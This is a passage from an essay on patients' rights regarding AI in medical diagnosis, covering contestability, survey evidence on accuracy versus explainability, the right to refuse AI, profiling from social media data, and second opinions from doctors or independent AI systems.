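The list fits systems that learn one diagnostic task from labelled examples. A hospital that used a general-purpose language model for diagnosis would have much more trouble with the items on training data and labelling. Such a model learns mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, most of which nobody has labelled for medical use. People later improve it by rating or writing sample answers, but the hospital is unlikely to know who they were. The AI Act requires makers of these models to publish a summary of the training content. The hospital could use this summary to describe the data in general terms, but probably not to say how well they represent patients like the man with the mole.

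Other items would be easier. The hospital could measure performance and bias on its own past cases. The model would readily list alternatives and give reasons, but fluent reasons do not prove that those reasons produced the answer.

Ploug and Holm assume that a locked model, one that no longer learns, always gives the same output for the same input. But language models often choose their words partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question. To investigate a complaint of bias, the hospital would have to keep the original answer and run each altered version of the case many times.

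If the law required full answers about training data and labelling, it might exclude language models however well they performed, and contestability would then reduce accuracy. A more workable rule might let a hospital make up for missing information about training by testing the system thoroughly on its own patients, since patients worried about bias mainly need to know whether the system works for people like them.

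### What people say they want

Ploug and Holm have also studied what the public wants. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint survey of 1,027 Danish adults. In this kind of survey, people choose repeatedly between invented options, and researchers work out how much each feature influenced them. Each person made 12 choices among three AI systems and could reject all three. Ploug and Holm also co-authored *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the survey for Singapore, where 596 people completed it in 2023.

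| Feature | Weight in Denmark | Weight in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether anyone has tested for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Performance | 6.6% | about 9% |
| Severity of the disease | 1.5% | about 11% |
| Diagnosis or treatment | 3.0% | about 5% |

The three features that mattered most all correspond to items on the 2020 list. But performance may rank so low because even the worst system in both surveys was as good as a doctor, so nobody had to consider one that would make their care worse. Ploug and colleagues chose this performance range because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce inferior systems, and they acknowledge that a wider range would probably have given performance more weight.

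A US study with a wider range supports this. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner, the largest effect in the study. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, and approval by the US regulator added 11.1.

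The results are closer to the Danish ones than they look. AI as good as a general practitioner already added 19.1 points, and making it better than a specialist added only 13.4 more, less than having a clinician present did. Bracic and colleagues did not test explainability, so their study cannot show whether people would give up accuracy for it. People did value representative training data. Oddly, they reacted no worse to data drawn disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people than to no information about the data, perhaps because they assumed the data were skewed when told nothing.

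Two British citizens' juries faced the choice between accuracy and explanation directly. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days hearing experts and discussing the question. They compared three automated systems:

- one less accurate than human experts, whose reasoning people could trace from start to finish
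- one as accurate as experts, which showed which factors mattered but not how
- one more accurate than experts, with no explanation

Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. Only nine chose it for recruitment and eight for criminal justice. The jurors reasoned that accuracy saves lives and kidneys, and that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group compared patients to lottery winners, who only need to know that they have won.

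This seems to contradict the Danish survey, but the difference is partly due to the quality of the explanations on offer. Danish respondents cared most about getting an explanation as good as a doctor's, and a weaker one was worth much less to them. On the survey's average scores, a system that performs as well as a doctor but gives a weaker explanation scores −0.59, and one that performs significantly better than a doctor but gives no explanation scores −0.57. The average Dane would thus have been roughly indifferent between options much like those on which the jurors agreed so strongly. The jurors' five days of discussion may explain some of the remaining difference, and so may their witnesses, who included a patient waiting for a kidney but no job applicant or defendant.

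The results of other surveys also depend on how researchers word the question. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2% preferred "a high degree of accuracy" with a comprehensible decision path to "a higher accuracy" without one. Patients were not told how much accuracy they would lose, and the loss may have sounded very small. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They found that people care more about understanding AI when the stakes are high, but also put accuracy first in those cases if they cannot have both.

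Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a rule entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances may be against people's wishes and interests. That is a good objection to banning accurate systems that nobody can explain, but a weaker one to Ploug and Holm's proposal, because patients who don't want the details need not ask for them. Even among the jurors, 10 of 36 in the stroke case and 13 in the kidney case thought it at least fairly important for the individual to get an explanation. Most items on the list, such as who is responsible and how the maker tested the system, would give patients who share that view some of what they want without making the diagnosis less accurate for others.

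## May a patient refuse AI, and who should give a second opinion?

Patients can contest an AI diagnosis only after receiving one, but some would rather keep AI out of their diagnosis altogether. In 2020 Ploug and Holm argued that patients should have a right to do so. A doctor would have to make the diagnosis and plan the treatment without AI advice. The right does not extend to all equipment that contains AI. The woman with the chest scan could insist that a radiologist read her image unaided, but she could not object to the software that runs the scanner.

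### Three reasons to refuse

The first reason is that doctors help patients work out what they want and act on it. A man with early prostate cancer may care more about avoiding incontinence than about a small gain in survival, and he may discover this only while talking to his doctor. Holm said in his 2024 lecture that AI advice usually assumes a fixed ranking of patients' interests. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reports that the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors propose another remedy, AI systems that adapt to each patient's attitude to risk. This reason is also weaker when AI only advises, because the doctor can still have the conversation.

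The second reason is that AI systems may be biased and are hard to inspect. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* that patients from groups poorly represented in a model's data may have good grounds to doubt that it works for them. Refusing helps such patients only if the doctor is less biased than the software, which patients usually can't check either.

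The third reason is political. Someone may fear that medical AI will put people out of work or leave hospitals dependent on a few companies, and may not want to contribute to that. In their 2023 paper, Ploug and Holm call this the best justification for the right, because it protects the citizen "as a political actor". They require the concerns to be rational and to satisfy "public reason", which roughly means that other citizens could recognise them as relevant whatever their own religion or ideology. Many patients seem to have such concerns. In a 2026 focus group study, *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, patients were generally open to AI but said they would reject it if hospitals used it to save money, hurry patients through or replace radiologists.

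The legal scholar Iñigo de Miguel Beriain replied in 2020 that patients should have the right, but not on this basis. If only rational concerns counted, someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. De Miguel Beriain bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead, and limits it in three situations:

- when honouring it would conflict with a doctor's duty not to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment
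- when it would cost too much
- when it would deprive other patients of adequate care

This seems the better basis. Hospitals respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion without examining the theology, and they are better at estimating costs than at judging beliefs. But the limits may eventually eliminate the right, because the more accurate AI becomes, the more easily a doctor can say that diagnosing without it would cause unnecessary harm.

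### Refusing a tool or demanding an alternative

According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a 2024 legal article, neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly gives patients a right to refuse automated medical decisions. If legislators created one, they would have to decide whether it also required hospitals to offer an alternative.

In their paper on language models, Temsah and colleagues distinguish between asking a hospital to refrain from something and asking it to provide something. They think a patient's claim can carry substantial weight when she doesn't want the hospital to send her records to an outside company. They find it harder to justify a claim to a separate service without AI, which would require staff, time and equipment. They also note that "no AI" can be an unclear request, since a hospital may use the same kind of model to write notes, search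 the literature and suggest treatments. The doctor should find out what the patient objects to, say which uses the hospital can avoid, and explain what avoiding them would mean for her care.

Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, expects care without AI to disappear in some areas. Laboratories already analyse blood with automated machines, and a patient who demanded manual analysis would seem odd today. Pruski accepts that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal, even one based on fears about human employment. But British courts cannot force doctors to give care against their professional judgement, so the patient might find nobody willing to treat her without AI. The World Health Organization, by contrast, advises health services not to deny essential care to people who withhold consent to AI.

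British professionals disagree about whether patients should be offered an alternative to AI. For *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues held workshops with 31 people, including software developers, pathologists, lawyers and patient representatives, about AI that examines cells from the oesophagus. One participant said that "the NHS is not designed for choice" and thought a focus on choice might even be unethical when resources are short. Others thought it might be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no other option. In a 2025 survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one respondent wrote that refusal is "not really a right that can be enacted" without an equally available alternative.

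Ploug and Holm want patients to be able to insist on a doctor's diagnosis, so the right to refuse AI has to include a right to that alternative. The extra work need not be unmanageable while few people use the right. Given the 44% saving in the Swedish breast screening trial, a woman who insisted on the old method would take up about 1.8 times as much of radiologists' reading time as a woman screened with AI. If one woman in twenty did so, total reading time would rise by about 4%. The greater difficulty will come later, if radiologists who seldom read scans without AI lose the skill to do so.

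In 2025, Ploug and his co-authors proposed a right to give or withdraw consent, which would require the hospital to ask before using AI. That helps patients who would never think to object. But if refusing AI means getting no care, the patient's consent is hardly free. Pruski doubts that most uses of AI need separate consent. UK law requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position, or this particular patient, would consider significant, and good software may add no such risks. Pruski still thinks it prudent for doctors to mention AI for now if it contributes substantially to a diagnosis, but considers evaluation and regulation better protection than an elaborate consent process.

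### Diagnosis from public data

The 2025 proposals also include a narrower right to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data. Such diagnosis or screening need not involve a doctor or hospital. A company could run software over someone's public posts, infer that she is depressed and never tell her.

Ploug defended such a right in March 2023 in *The Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*. Researchers had reported that AI could predict depression from Instagram photographs and tweets. Ploug argues that nobody should profile people this way without their explicit informed consent, because the profiling exposes them to social control and stigma. For instance, an employer might quietly reject an applicant whom software labelled as depressed, and people who expected such screening might stop writing openly about their lives.

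The GDPR offers incomplete protection. It restricts the processing of health data, but *Deep Learning With Anaphora Resolution for the Detection of Tweeters With Depression*, a 2021 study, points out that it makes an exception for data the person has "manifestly made public". A company might rely on that exception, although it is not obvious that someone who publishes holiday photographs has also published a diagnosis. The right Ploug proposes would settle the matter in that person's favour.

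Researchers are still developing such tools. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, published in July 2026, describes a model that looks for signs of the disorder in public Reddit posts. The researchers acknowledge that the posters had not explicitly consented and warn that others could use such tools for workplace surveillance or advertising.

The predictions may be poor. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, a 2022 study, found that social media data had low predictive power for individuals. Newer models may do better, but Ploug's argument doesn't depend on accurate predictions, because people can lose a job over a label just as easily when it is false.

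In *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023), Ploug replied to two objections from a published comment on his paper. The first was that people may sometimes prefer social control based on accurate AI predictions. This is somewhat persuasive when the alternative is control based on prejudice, but not when nobody would otherwise have judged the person's mental health. The second objection, that allowing people to consent burdens them unfairly, is harder to dismiss, because a job applicant may feel unable to refuse an employer who asks. Banning some uses regardless of consent would protect the applicant better, and legislators would then be regulating by risk again.

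### The argument for a second opinion

A second opinion lets the patient keep the benefits of AI and have its result checked. It must be independent, so the first doctor's view must not influence it. Ploug and Holm argue for the right from five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate and biased decisions.
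3. Consent and refusal protect people less effectively against this harm than a second opinion.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of it.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.

They recognise that a right to protect oneself does not by itself oblige a hospital to provide anything. So they need the last two premises to show that second opinions are an acceptable way to secure that protection, much as informed consent is an acceptable way to secure autonomy.

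Ploug and Holm give three reasons for the third premise. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but does nothing to correct them. She also loses its benefits. And as those benefits grow, she may give up her right to refuse to get them, whereas she can ask for a second opinion and still have AI. They say only empirical studies can settle the last point.

The loss of benefits is the strongest of these reasons. The first reason is partly wrong, because a second opinion may correct one patient's diagnosis but doesn't change the software. A second opinion also doesn't help someone who objects to sharing her data or to AI's effects on society. The right to refuse AI and the right to a second opinion serve different purposes, so the argument doesn't justify dropping the first once patients have the second.

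The fifth premise depends largely on cost and time. Currently, patients can get a second opinion only when treatment is not urgent, because another doctor needs time to study the case. Ploug and Holm want to extend the right to some urgent care, where time pressure makes doctors more likely to over-rely on AI. Software could give a second opinion fast enough in these cases. They would let whoever pays for care set criteria, such as how important the decision is and how likely the system is to be wrong.

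### Is AI a special case?

Doctors make mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why the right should apply specifically to AI. They first argue that a doctor can state all the premises of a diagnosis and replicate the reasoning step by step, which nobody can do for a complex AI model. But in their 2020 paper on contestability, they called doctors black boxes too and saw no relevant difference that would justify a double standard. The 2020 view is more plausible. The weaker claim that a doctor can discuss reasons with a patient and adapt them to her situation still holds, but in the cases that concern Holm, a doctor is present anyway.

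Their second argument is based on automation bias and deskilling, but doctors seem to defer to human experts about as readily as to AI. Ploug and Holm also concede that serious deskilling would affect diagnoses made without AI, and so might support a general right to a second opinion.

The third argument concerns systematic errors. If a locked model gets a diagnosis wrong, they say, asking it again will not help, whereas a doctor can reconsider. But even a locked language model may answer differently the second time.

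How much it helps to run a model again depends on the kind of error it makes. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. Model A has a random 10% chance of error on every case, while model B always gets the same 10% of cases wrong. If a clinic runs A three times and takes the majority answer, it will be right 97.2% of the time. Repeated runs of B will still be right only 90% of the time. Real language models probably fall somewhere in between, giving unstable answers on some cases and consistently wrong ones on others.

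Ploug and Holm write that it would be worrying if an AI system changed its diagnosis within a short time. Such a change would also be a useful warning, provided that somebody ran the system more than once. Their argument still holds for errors that a model repeats, which are more dangerous because no change in diagnosis reveals them. But doctors can share these persistent errors. Pruski notes that biased training has affected how both clinicians and AI assess skin conditions in people with darker skin.

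A right to a second opinion on any serious diagnosis would therefore be easier to defend than one limited to AI diagnoses. The best reason to start with AI is that a flawed model can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

### How accurate are AI and doctors now?

In 2023 Ploug and Holm assumed that AI was roughly as accurate as doctors at reading medical images and might soon be much better. They relied mainly on a 2019 review that found 20,530 papers, only 25 of which had usable comparisons between AI and professionals.

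Later results favour AI more strongly. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or a system asks questions and orders tests. Their system reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, while experienced generalist doctors averaged 20%. The doctors could not look anything up or consult colleagues, and most patients do not have such rare diseases, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary practice. The Swedish screening trial tested routine care, but radiologists were always involved, so it cannot show how well the software performs alone.

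The second premise still holds, since a system that is right 80% of the time misdiagnoses one patient in five. But a patient who refuses AI may now give up more than she would have in 2023, and a doctor's second opinion is not necessarily the safer one.

Ploug and Holm had already proposed that patients should also have a right to be offered an AI diagnosis if AI is likely to produce a better outcome, even when no doctor can explain or reconstruct the diagnosis. They argue that health services owe patients the best available care, and that the public expects it. Information about the system and a second opinion from another AI would protect the patient in place of a doctor's full explanation. This right would let patients choose a fully automated decision, which GDPR Article 22 lets people avoid in some cases.

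Gerdes (2025) warns that putting accuracy before explainability could lead to "a kind of double paternalism", in which the patient has to trust a doctor who has to trust the software. This is a real danger if hospitals impose unexplained diagnoses, but less of one if they only offer them. Most members of the British citizens' juries preferred the more accurate system in medical cases. The hospital would still need evidence that the system does better for patients like the one being treated, and not only on average.

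### A doctor or another AI?

Ploug and Holm think the second opinion could come from a doctor or an independent AI system, and for now they favour letting patients choose. The AI system could cost less, spare doctors' time and perhaps be more accurate. A doctor could be more transparent, and patients may trust a doctor more, but independent medical judgement may become scarce if doctors come to rely on AI. They add that evidence on performance, cost and use may eventually justify offering only the AI opinion.

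An AI giving a second opinion must be "substantially independent" of the first system, but Ploug and Holm leave open what that requires. To see why independence matters, suppose two systems each answer 1,000 yes-or-no diagnostic questions and get 900 right. If their errors are independent, the second system will be wrong on 10 of the first system's 100 errors and on 90 of the other 900 cases. The table compares this with two systems that share 60 errors.

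| | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| First system's errors that the second catches | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

When two AI systems share errors, they disagree less often, so the second opinion looks more reassuring even though it catches fewer than half as many mistakes as it would if their errors were independent. A patient who heard that both systems agreed could not tell whether they shared errors.

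Shared errors appear to be common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (This is not the same as sharing 60% of their errors, as in the example.) More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The models were not making diagnoses, so hospitals cannot apply the figure directly. But buying from another company does not guarantee independence, so a hospital should run both systems on past cases with known outcomes and count the errors they share.

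Even if the two systems were perfectly independent, the patient would not know which to believe when they disagreed, because in both columns each system is right in exactly half of the disagreements. A third independent system would be right in 162 of the 180 disputed cases in the first column, but it might be hard to find. For the woman with the shadow on her scan, a biopsy would be better evidence than another reading of the same image.

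When a doctor and an AI system disagree, the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel recommend asking another doctor. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) reply that this is sometimes right but cannot be a general rule, since the doctor and the AI may both be wrong or both partly right. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to wait and monitor the patient closely. Medical guidelines give no definitive answer, and the patient is afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience with them. Another doctor's opinion could improve the risk estimates, but the choice also depends on how much the patient fears a bleed compared with a clot.
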